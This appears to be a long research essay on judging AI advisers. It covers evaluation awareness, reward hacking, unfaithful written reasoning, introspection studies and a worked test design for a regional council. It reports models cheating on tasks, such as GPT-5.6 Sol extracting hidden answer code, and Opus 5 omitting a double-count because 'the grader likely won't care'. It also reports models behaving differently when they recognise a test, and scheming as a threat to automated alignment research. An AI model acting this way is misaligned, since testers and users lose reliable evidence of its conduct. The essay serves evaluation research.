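Anthropic also looks inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator examined each audit transcript with interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal activity into something people can read. A judge model then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored that high, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic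 for publishing no estimate of how far this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic had estimated part of the first quantity in the formula above, but not the second.

Different measures of a test's realism can also give different results. Anthropic applied two to Sonnet 5: a probe of its internal activity, and a follow-up question asking the model how likely the conversation was to be a test. Both picked out fully synthetic scenarios. When scenarios were built from real work sessions, the model's answers distinguished them from the original sessions, but the probe did not. The answers did not distinguish invented scenarios run on a real computer system from real use.

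*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as well as in American models. Infobae reports that OpenAI expects the ability to grow because more capable models more easily notice made-up data, inconsistent replies from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. A newer model may therefore recognise a scenario as artificial even if older models took it to be real.

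### What recognition changes

Models can behave worse in a test than in real use, although one might expect them to behave better when they notice a test. In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how well six models heeded warnings in a test and in roughly comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

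The models stated that they were in a test in 57 to 84 percent of the test cases and in 5 to 24 percent of the real ones. But when Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was being evaluated, its performance did not change significantly. Performance did depend on what the model took the evaluation to be testing. Models that correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. Those that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material succeeded 22.8 percent of the time, perhaps because they treated the warning itself as a planted instruction. Telling models the right or wrong objective moved their results in opposite directions, which is better evidence that the perceived objective affects performance than the comparison of guesses.

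A small experiment on a newer model had the opposite result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. Adding a sentence that identified the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the rate to 7 percent. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task. The sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked more by revealing the objective, as in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, than by revealing that the task was a test.

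In the same investigation, Fable 5.2 almost never took the shortcut in most of the other purpose-built tasks, but it exploited a flaw in the scoring system of an ordinary programming task. A tester who had used only the purpose-built tasks would have overrated its honesty.

Observation can also affect a model's answers more on one subject than on another, so a model that is steady on one may not be steady on the other. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study of ten mostly older models that faced everyday dilemmas under a rule to set aside some value, such as sympathy. Models followed the rule more often when the prompt suggested that someone might monitor their answers. The difference averaged about 5 percentage points for the least affected model and about 50 for the most affected. It also depended on which value the rule concerned,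 though the researchers worded each rule differently and could not fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

### Suppressing the signs of a test inside the model

A tester can also keep the scenario the same and change the model. As a language model processes text, it produces lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. To find the pattern associated with being in a test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 pairs of prompts, one describing a test with a simulated user and the other an ordinary conversation. It subtracted the activations for the ordinary conversations from those for the tests, then ran its evaluations again while weakening the resulting pattern. As a control, it did the same with patterns unrelated to tests, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

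One of the four test-related patterns Anthropic tried had a clear effect. Weakening it made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often and behave moderately worse in the automated audit, mainly by cooperating more with harmful requests. The altered model still behaved better than an unaltered Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had run this kind of experiment on Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and later repeated it on Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that cooperation with misuse rose again but deception changed little.

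Anthropic offers two explanations for the result with Opus 4.6, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than its test results suggest. Or suspicion that a request is fake may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the experiment removed an ability that the model would have in real use.

The results that matter more to someone seeking advice changed little. Opus 4.6 almost never flattered the simulated users, with or without the pattern, and its accuracy on two sets of practical biology questions stayed about the same. This is modest evidence that recognising a test has more effect on whether a model agrees to do something than on how well it answers factual questions. But the suppression was incomplete, since signs of recognition remained inside the model even when it no longer wrote about tests.

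### When the same tests guide training and decide release

A test can lose value because the model recognises that it is being tested, but also because of how the developer uses the test. Developers often run the same tests on many versions of a model, fix the faults these reveal, and release a version that passes. Anyone who knows this can predict that the released model will have passed, so the result gives them little new information about how the model reasons.

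How strongly a pass still indicates sound reasoning depends on what the developer does after a failure. Suppose a sound version passes 95 percent of the time and an unsound one 30 percent, so that a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 in favour of soundness. If the developer discards every failed version and trains an entirely new one, that ratio still applies to the version that finally passes, because it passed on its only attempt and most unsound versions would have failed.

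Now suppose the developer instead keeps adjusting an unsound version in ways that don't make it sound. If each adjustment gives it a fresh 30 percent chance of passing, the chance that it passes at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 percent

A sound model is almost certain to pass within ten attempts, so the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.03. A pass is then hardly better evidence than the system's own claim to be sound. Training directly on the tested cases can weaken the evidence just as much, and faster, because the model may learn to handle only those cases.

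A developer can protect a test by keeping it out of training and running it once, on the finished model. If the model fails and the developer repairs it and runs the test again, the test has started to guide training. A lucky pass is much less likely if testers invent new attacks for each version instead of using a fixed list. Still, a developer who stops when the best testers find nothing has chosen a model whose remaining faults are the ones those testers miss. Test results from earlier versions help because a model that was learning to hide a fault would probably hide it badly at first. Clean results throughout training are therefore better evidence than a clean result at the end.

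### One test and three results

Even an honest test by outsiders may not give a single result. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR set the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR then estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

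GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in this way. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored such attempts:

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
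| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, though all of them come from the same runs. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, measures how often the model does a task as instructed. It may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not cheated. Counting cheating as success overstates its ability at the tasks themselves. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considers none of the figures robust, and relied on other test scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

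METR found the visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better. METR thinks that ruling this out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Some outsiders have since obtained part of that access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One will spend six weeks studying how well the company's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine its safeguards. Such detection depends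 heavily on whether the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning it uses.

### Written reasoning

Most leading models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A tester who reads these steps can find that a right answer rests on a bad reason, or that the model classified the situation as a test. But the steps are also model output, and the model may have reached its answer in another way.

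In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note pointing to one of the answers, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. The researchers knew the hint had made the difference because they had added it themselves.

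During training, Opus 4.6 was asked for the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24 square centimetres, but the answer key used for training listed 48. The model repeatedly worked out 24 but kept writing 48, complained that a demon had possessed it, and finally answered 48. Anthropic has not seen this kind of distress in ordinary use, but the case shows that a model can write out correct reasoning and still give an answer that contradicts it.

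A model's reasoning might also contain information hidden in its wording, which a human reader would miss. Anthropic tested for this by training one copy of the base model behind Opus 4.6 on 11,000 samples of mathematical reasoning and another on paraphrases of those samples. Paraphrasing would have destroyed most hidden content. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics competition, so the useful information was probably in the plain meaning of the text, at least for mathematics.

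These results may not apply to the next model. Sonnet 5 sometimes wrote dense passages with the spaces missing. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that a reader could learn less from it about what the model was doing. Training can also make the text less informative, because a model penalised for reasoning that looks bad may stop writing it down but still act on it. METR therefore credits OpenAI for avoiding training against its models' written reasoning.

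### Internal representations

Interpretability researchers try to study a model's reasoning through its activations instead of its text. For Opus 5, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions. In one task, the model was checking expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both and point out the overlap. At the same moment, the tool produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without noting the overlap.

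If the translation is right, it explains why the model dropped the note. But the translation comes from another model, which may give a familiar explanation for activity that means something else. Anthropic also applied the tool mostly to transcripts its monitors had already flagged, and to an earlier version of Opus 5, so the examples do not show how often the released model does this.

Small error rates can also add up. To estimate how often Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested without saying so, Anthropic used a similar tool to describe the activations at 50 points in each transcript, and counted the model as aware if any description suggested it. If such a tool wrongly suggested awareness at 2 percent of points, with independent errors, this rule would flag 64 percent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of transcripts from a model with no awareness. A tester therefore needs to know how often the tool wrongly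 suggests awareness.

The evidence is better when something outside the tool confirms it. In the triangle case, a tool applied to the activations produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48" while the model was still processing the question. Anthropic already knew that training had rewarded 48, so it had good reason to believe the reading. A sign that the model recalled an answer it appeared to work out is about the most useful thing such tools can offer someone judging whether a model reasons soundly.

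### Self-reports

Testers can ask a model what is going on inside it, which would be the simplest method. When Anthropic interviewed Opus 5 about its own circumstances, 96.9 percent of the responses included a warning that its reports about itself were unreliable. A tester can learn little from a warning that comes with almost every answer, and Anthropic suspects models pick up some of these doubts from their training data.

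To find out whether self-reports are ever accurate, an experimenter needs to know the right answer. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found a way to arrange this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025):

1. He found the pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as text written in capitals.
2. He added the pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation.
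3. He asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

The model had to report the injection before writing anything that might reveal the concept. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 runs with nothing injected, it never reported an injection.

Even with a hit rate of 20 percent, the model's reports of injected thoughts are informative because false alarms are rare. By the rule of three, the false alarm rate is probably below 3 percent. A report therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 20/3, or about 6.7, and would raise a 50 percent suspicion of an injection to at least 87 percent. The absence of a report is almost uninformative, since its ratio is about 80/97 and it would lower the same suspicion only to about 45 percent. These numbers come from injections that Lindsey controlled,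 not from the model's opinion of its own introspection.

Later experiments show that such numbers apply only narrowly. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Ely Hahami and colleagues also got a 20 percent hit rate from a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, but performance collapsed when they reworded the question or offered a choice of concepts. Yet the same model could sort injections into four levels of strength with up to 70 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

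In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model. At first the model reported fewer than 1 percent of the injections, although its internal activity contained clear signs of them. When the prompt accurately explained how a model might detect an injection, the rate rose to roughly 40 percent, with almost no increase in false alarms. A model's denial may therefore show only that the tester asked in the wrong way.

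Noticing a planted concept is also very different from judging one's own reasoning. A tester who wants to use a model's reports about its reasoning has to measure how accurate those particular reports are. Stated confidence is the easiest to check, because she can compare it with how often the answers are right. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 gave a surprising number of confident answers when it was in fact unsure, so its confidence needs checking before anyone relies on it. The best questions for this are ones she asks in her ordinary work and learns the answers to later, because they test the system in real use.

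## Whether soundness on checkable questions carries over to questions nobody can check

A person who asks an AI system for weather forecasts soon learns how good they are, but a woman who asks it whether to close her shop and work abroad may never learn whether its advice was good. If she goes and is unhappy, she still won't know whether staying would have been worse.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts intellectual work by how people evaluate it. In some work, people try to improve a number, such as a model's error rate. In what he calls normal science, experiments and mathematics constrain what researchers can claim. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue about a claim. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance but isn't conceptual research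 in this sense, because people could test it with observation and mathematics. A prediction about 2060 is an example of conceptual research because people have to evaluate it before they can see the outcome.

Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, since they go on disagreeing about it for so long. Yet advice about values and long-range strategy depends on such research. Judging whether an AI system is sound involves the same difficulty, because a tester can measure how well it reasons on questions with known answers but has no answer key for whether it reasons as well on other questions.

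### Reasons to expect carry-over

Some reasoning skills are general. Noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises is much the same skill in a contract dispute as in an argument about ethics. People also rely on an adviser's track record when they can't check the advice. A client who has seen her lawyer win several cases will ask him whether to settle the next one, though if she settles she will never learn how the trial would have gone.

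Experiments suggest that language models can apply what they learn from easier questions to harder ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) used four sets of questions, ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. Models that had learned from easy questions often did relatively well on hard ones, sometimes as well as models that had learned from hard questions. The result held for several training methods and seven measures of difficulty, including school grade.

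Carry-over was less complete in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), which trained the 7-billion-parameter model Llemma on easy mathematics problems, hard ones, or both. The model had trouble moving from easy problems to hard ones and from hard to easy, and training on both worked best overall. OpenAI's 2023 experiments had already found that a strong model taught by a weaker one can avoid some of its teacher's mistakes.

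The hard questions in all these experiments had known answers, which were needed for scoring. Carlsmith suggests training a system on problems of difficulty 1, testing it at difficulty 2, and using the result to predict how it will do at difficulty 3, where nobody can check its answers.

How much this supports the prediction depends on what else could explain success at difficulty 2. The system might reason well in general, or only on the kinds of question for which its training rewarded correct answers. If difficulty 2 means harder school mathematics, both hypotheses predict success, so success gives almost no reason to prefer the first. The tester needs questions from a field where training could not reward correct answers but where she knows the answers. If a generally sound system would pass such a test 80 percent of the time and a system that is sound only where training rewarded correct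 answers would pass 20 percent of the time, a pass favors general soundness with a likelihood ratio of 4.

### Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith argues that AI systems may be able to do this research safely and as well as the best human researchers, even though some of it is conceptual. He starts with the experimental part, which people can evaluate about as well as they evaluate other sciences. Once AI systems can do that part, they can run huge numbers of experiments on ways of evaluating research, and people can use the best methods on conceptual work. He doesn't think this is circular, and compares it to building an AI system that does physics, which people could do without first doing much physics themselves.

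His argument relies on two ways of evaluating an answer. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by studying its claims or by looking into the process that produced it, including the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most evaluation mixes the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent and because he doubts that Bob could invent such a story. A superintelligent Bob could invent it, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. People who can't judge an answer themselves must therefore rely more on what they know about the process that produced it, including how the system behaved on questions they could check.

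Carlsmith sets three conditions for success:

- **Evaluation.** People must find adequate ways to evaluate the research, especially where neither experiments nor formal methods can test it.
- **Scheming.** Developers must prevent AI systems from secretly working to undermine the research, or find a way to get safe, high-quality work even from systems that would like to.
- **Resources.** Developers must provide enough time, data, computing power and staff.

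He thinks failure on any of these is plausible. Scheming would also invalidate the step-by-step argument, because a scheming system could answer well at difficulties 1 and 2 to make people trust it at difficulty 3.

A comment on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that work on making AI more capable has an advantage over alignment work that no amount of effort can remove. Developers can measure capability by something like revenue, but they have to rely on fallible human judgement to assess alignment. They can also recover from a failed attempt to improve capability, while a failure of alignment might be permanent. Carlsmith accepts much of this but hopes that experiments can improve human judgement. That hope depends on whether methods that work on checkable research also work on research nobody can check.

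### What training rewards when nobody can check

The main argument against carry-over is that training rewards whatever the people or programs doing the scoring approve of. In an invented example, judges approve of answers at these rates:

| Answer | If judges can check it | If judges can't check it |
|---|---|---|
| Right and plainly written | 95% | 50% |
| Right and persuasively written | 95% | 75% |
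| Wrong and plainly written | 5% | 40% |
| Wrong and persuasively written | 5% | 65% |

When judges can check an answer, being right raises approval by 90 percentage points and being persuasive adds nothing, but when they can't check it, being right adds 10 points and being persuasive adds 25. A system trained on both kinds of question could learn to reason carefully about the checkable ones and to persuade people about the others, and its excellent record on the checkable ones wouldn't show that this had happened.

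A developer could avoid rewarding persuasion by training only on questions with answer keys. The system's performance on other questions would then depend entirely on how well its reasoning carried over to them. Carlsmith thinks AI systems may come to do hard-to-evaluate work in this way, but that doing so might require more powerful systems, which would pose a greater risk of scheming.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has worried for years that AI systems will become powerful before they become good at philosophy. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview published by the research organisation Forethought, he discusses whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag, given in a reader's comment on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from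 the Intelligence Explosion*, is that AI systems need far more data than people do to learn something. They can make up for this in games, mathematics and programming, where data and feedback are plentiful, but not in philosophy or long-range strategy.

Dai's deeper concern is metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works and makes progress. He thinks people understand how science works much better than how philosophy does. As *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?* explains, an AI system might hold bad assumptions about ethics or decision theory and still have enough practical intelligence to cause a disaster. Dai proposes understanding philosophical progress well enough to write it down as a formal method and program it into an AI system. People could then inspect the method for soundness instead of guessing from the system's other work. But nobody has such a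 method, and some of Dai's critics doubt that there is one correct way to do philosophy.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith shares part of Dai's worry. He describes philosophy as a way to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, which advanced AI systems will have to do constantly. He expects them to become capable of doing this in ways people would endorse on reflection, but worries more about whether they will be disposed to. A good record in mathematics is mainly evidence of capability, so it does less to address his worry about disposition.

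Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives manipulation as one example. Suppose a system is trying to avoid manipulating a user but isn't sure whether a certain way of presenting a choice would manipulate her. It could ask her, but it may be able to predict that she will approve if the question is worded one way and object if it is worded another. Her answer would then depend on the influence she was meant to judge. He adds that many philosophical mistakes do little lasting harm and that systems can often just ask people what they want.

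Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* proposes a series of steps for producing AI systems that are better at philosophy than people are now, starting with philosophers evaluating AI systems. This first step is feasible because philosophers agree reasonably well about which arguments are good, even when they disagree about the answers. But a system trained on their evaluations would learn to produce arguments that philosophers admire, and these don't always have true conclusions.

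### How a novice can choose between experts

This problem is older than AI. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether someone who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't judge the question herself. He examines five kinds of evidence she might use. Some of them work less well when the experts are machines.

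A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while another leaves several unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns against giving much weight to how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, since a skilled debater can do that without knowing the subject. This evidence is weaker still with chatbots, because nearly all of them reply quickly and smoothly, and they can produce what looks like an answer to any objection.

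**Agreement from other experts.** The value of a second opinion depends on how often the second expert would agree with the first if the first were wrong. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim that both experts believe. Then

ratio for both = P(first believes H, if H is true) / P(first believes H, if H is false) × P(second agrees, if H is true) / P(second agrees, if H is false)

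where the last two probabilities assume that the first expert already believes H. If the first expert's opinion has a ratio of 4, it raises a 50 percent belief to 80 percent. A second expert who would agree 90 percent of the time in either case multiplies the ratio by 1, so the belief stays at 80 percent. One who would agree 90 percent of the time if H is true and 30 percent if it is false multiplies the ratio by 3, and the belief rises to about 92 percent.

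In Goldman's extreme case, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no support to his opinion, however many of them there are. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A tester can partly sidestep the dispute by measuring how often one AI model agrees with another when the other is right and when it is wrong. But she can do this only on questions with known answers, so she has to assume that this pattern, too, carries over to questions nobody can check.

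Appraisals by other experts include academic degrees and professional qualifications. An AI system can also pass a professional examination, but its pass is weaker evidence of other abilities than a person's would be. Employers know from long experience that people who pass a law examination can usually also tell when a client has misunderstood a question or left out something important, but can't assume that these abilities go together in an AI system.

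Experts' interests can bias their conclusions. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system's developer also has commercial interests, and may have trained the system to please its users. Bias is easier to test for in a machine than in a person, because a tester can ask for the same recommendation many times, changing only which company makes the product or which answer the user hopes to hear. But if every developer trains its systems to please, comparing several systems won't reveal the bias they share.

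Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can check this record even if she couldn't judge the expert's answers when they were given, because some answers become easy to check later. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic's advice got the car running. People trained by experts with proven records may also deserve some trust.

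An expert's track record on checkable questions gives the strongest evidence when the expert is a machine, which can answer thousands of test questions. But the record covers only questions whose answers a novice can eventually check, and a novice can never check whether using pigs in medical experiments is morally acceptable. Some philosophers also object that a novice needs expertise to properly apply criteria like Goldman's for judging experts. Goldman calls his own conclusion mixed and thinks a novice's position is often daunting.

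### Research judged by people who had done it

AI research involves both kinds of question. Anyone can check whether a program runs, but whether a result deserves publication is a matter of judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI system handles both. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 for model use, plus computing power for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then graded its papers as conference reviewers would.

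The agents did all the engineering without human help, and the directions they proposed were close to those the researchers had taken. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished early with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their papers had not met their own standard.

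These results are evidence that soundness on checkable questions does not easily carry over to questions nobody can check. Opus 4.8 also beat the best human ideas for training measurable faults out of smaller models, but in that work a program scored each attempt and the model could try again. In this case it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer, and it did that badly.

The agents' own reviews of their work were more perceptive. They had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the authors later raised, and over dozens of rounds their self-review never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This suggests that a model may recognise poor research before it can produce good research, so a user might get more from its criticism than from its plans. But a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected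 these papers, so a tester would have to show the AI reviewers good papers too to find out whether they had any judgement.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better. The researchers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Blind reviewers would have had neither bias, but their judgments can be inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

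### Hiding the answer from the judge

Kirgis and colleagues hid the original findings from the agents, but the judges knew them. To imitate a question that nobody can check, an experimenter has to hide a known answer from the judge. The judge uses the AI system to reach a conclusion, and the experimenter compares that conclusion with the known answer. The debates about stories the judges had not read worked this way, but the debaters could quote the stories, which contained the answers.

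Carlsmith proposes versions closer to conceptual research. Experimenters could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people notice the mistakes. They could also build a simulated society, ask for predictions about its future, and then run the simulation to check them.

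Tests with planted mistakes come closest to the advice people want about values, because they can use philosophical arguments without requiring agreement about which philosophical theory is true. The experimenter inserts a false step and so knows where it is. If an AI adviser helps the judge find it, that is evidence that the adviser can recognise bad reasoning in philosophy. It is weaker evidence that the adviser can recognise faults in good philosophers' arguments, which are probably harder to find than planted ones.

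These tests also depend on the system not recognising them as tests. A system that reasons carefully only when it infers that someone can check its answer, and otherwise argues persuasively, would pass any test it recognised. The experimenter therefore has to make the questions look like ones nobody can settle.

### Testing for intellectual virtues

In 2026 several writers proposed testing AI advisers for good intellectual habits as well as for right answers. Forethought's *Design Sketches* calls these tests epistemic virtue evals. They would look for bias, flattery and manipulation. A system might also offer a "pedantic mode" that avoids even ambiguously misleading statements. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* recommends such tests because an honest, well-calibrated adviser might warn people against letting AI systems improve themselves without control. It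 quotes Dai's similar suggestion that a strategically competent system might realise it was not yet good enough at philosophy or strategy for uncontrolled self-improvement to be safe, and help people arrange a pause. The paper also warns that developers have an incentive to train such concerns out of their systems.

Changing one's mind for good reasons is one virtue a tester could look for. *On the value of changing your mind* argues that doing this is the strongest evidence a person can give that she has no ulterior motive for how she forms her beliefs. Someone who has been right all along has never had the chance to show this commitment to good reasons.

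A chatbot that changes its mind is harder to interpret, because training may have taught it to give in to users, who like to win arguments. The tester therefore needs bad objections as well as good ones. Suppose she asks for advice on questions without known answers and responds with 20 sound objections and 20 unsound ones, each in a fresh conversation and all equally long and confident. If the chatbot changes its recommendation after 18 of each, it is giving way whether or not the objection is sound. If it does so after only one of each, it is stubborn. If it does so after 16 of the sound objections and three of the unsound ones, it is responding to their quality.

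A user can run this test without knowing the right advice, but she must know which objections are sound. She could make the unsound ones herself by inserting a false step, as in Carlsmith's proposal. She should also include objections that the system's developer is unlikely to have used in training.

A pass would show that the adviser responds to reasons on questions where nobody can check its conclusions, which is more relevant to those questions than a high score in mathematics. It would not show that the adviser's first recommendation was good, or that the adviser would think of an important consideration nobody had raised. Two advisers could pass and still give opposite advice about the shop because one values security more. A failure is easier to act on than a pass. If the adviser abandons its recommendation after a good objection and also, in a separate conversation, after a silly one,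 the woman has learned that its advice depends on what she says last.

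## How a check could be designed in advance, with a worked example

A public body that will ask a chatbot for advice hundreds of times can build a proper test of it. A woman deciding whether to close her shop can't do that for a single decision, though she can try a few objections on the chatbot. The case below is invented, as are its numbers, except those taken from named studies.

A regional council wants an AI system to advise it on housing, buses and flood protection. Officials would send the system a brief with several options. It would return a memo that recommends one and gives reasons, costs and the probabilities of the main effects. The council has a year before it needs the advice, so it can test the system before anyone depends on it.

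### Fixing the pass marks

The council first lists the kinds of advice it wants from the system. It leaves out legal opinions, emergencies and questions that depend mainly on values, such as how much to delay drivers for a safer street. Without the list, officials might later treat a good test result on bus routes as permission to ask the system about anything.

It then defines a serious failure as a fault that would change the recommendation if corrected. An invented study is a serious failure if the recommendation depends on it, but a misspelt street name is not.

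The check has four parts, and the council sets a pass mark for each before testing. If it waited for the results, it could talk itself into accepting almost any score.

| Part | Material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed questions | 150 briefs whose right answer the examiners know | At most 4 briefs with a serious failure |
| Open forecasts | 100 questions about the region that events will settle within six months | A better Brier score than repeating last year's figures, and at most 0.02 worse than the council's own planners |
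| Paired items | 60 pairs of briefs where the advice should stay the same, and 60 where it should change | At least 54 right of each kind |
| Planted flaws | 40 policy arguments with a flaw and 40 without | At least 28 flaws found, and at most 4 sound arguments rejected |

The mark for the sealed questions comes from a calculation. Suppose a sound system fails seriously on 1 percent of briefs and an unsound one on 5 percent.

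| Failures allowed in 150 briefs | Sound system passes | Unsound system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | Under 0.1% |
| 3 | 94% | 5% |
| 4 | 98% | 13% |

Demanding a perfect score would reject most sound systems. The council allows four failures, although three looks best in the table, because a system has to pass all four parts. If each part independently rejected 6.5 percent of sound systems, the whole check would reject 1 − 0.935⁴, or about 24 percent of them. At 2 percent for each part, it would reject about 8 percent. The council accepts that allowing four failures means this part alone will miss more unsound systems.

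### Freezing the version

The council records the exact model, its instructions, its settings and the tools it can use, and the supplier agrees to keep that version available. Otherwise the six months of forecasts could come from a system that nobody can buy any more.

Even a frozen system can give different answers to the same question. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that identical reruns of one model, with its randomness setting at zero, changed whether the answer was correct on 8 percent of questions. The council therefore runs each sealed brief three times and counts the brief as failed if any memo contains a serious failure.

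### Writing and holding the questions

Retired officials and academics from another region write the questions. None of them uses the system or works for the council or the supplier. For the sealed briefs, they use past decisions whose results appear only in unpublished evaluations, so the model cannot have had access to the answers.

Two writers answer each brief without seeing each other's work. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* to judge how AI models report news. They locked their test questions before each run and did not publish them. They wanted agreement of at least 0.67 among their experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts reached 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral, but only 0.65 on which way it leaned. A council should expect its own experts to have similar trouble agreeing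 on political slant, and should drop any criterion they cannot apply consistently. Most of the paper's authors work at Forum AI, a company that builds such evaluations, and they accept that expert consensus is not the same as truth.

The writers publish a digest of the answer key before the test so that they can later show nobody changed it. A digest is a short code that a program calculates from a file. It reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters the file. However, it cannot show that nobody read the key. *CrossAudit* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers published a digest of the defects they had planted, but still had to stop calling the trial sealed after an AI agent from a second company reviewed their work.

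The forecasts are about local matters such as bus passenger numbers and planning applications. No prediction market covers these, so the system cannot copy a market price.

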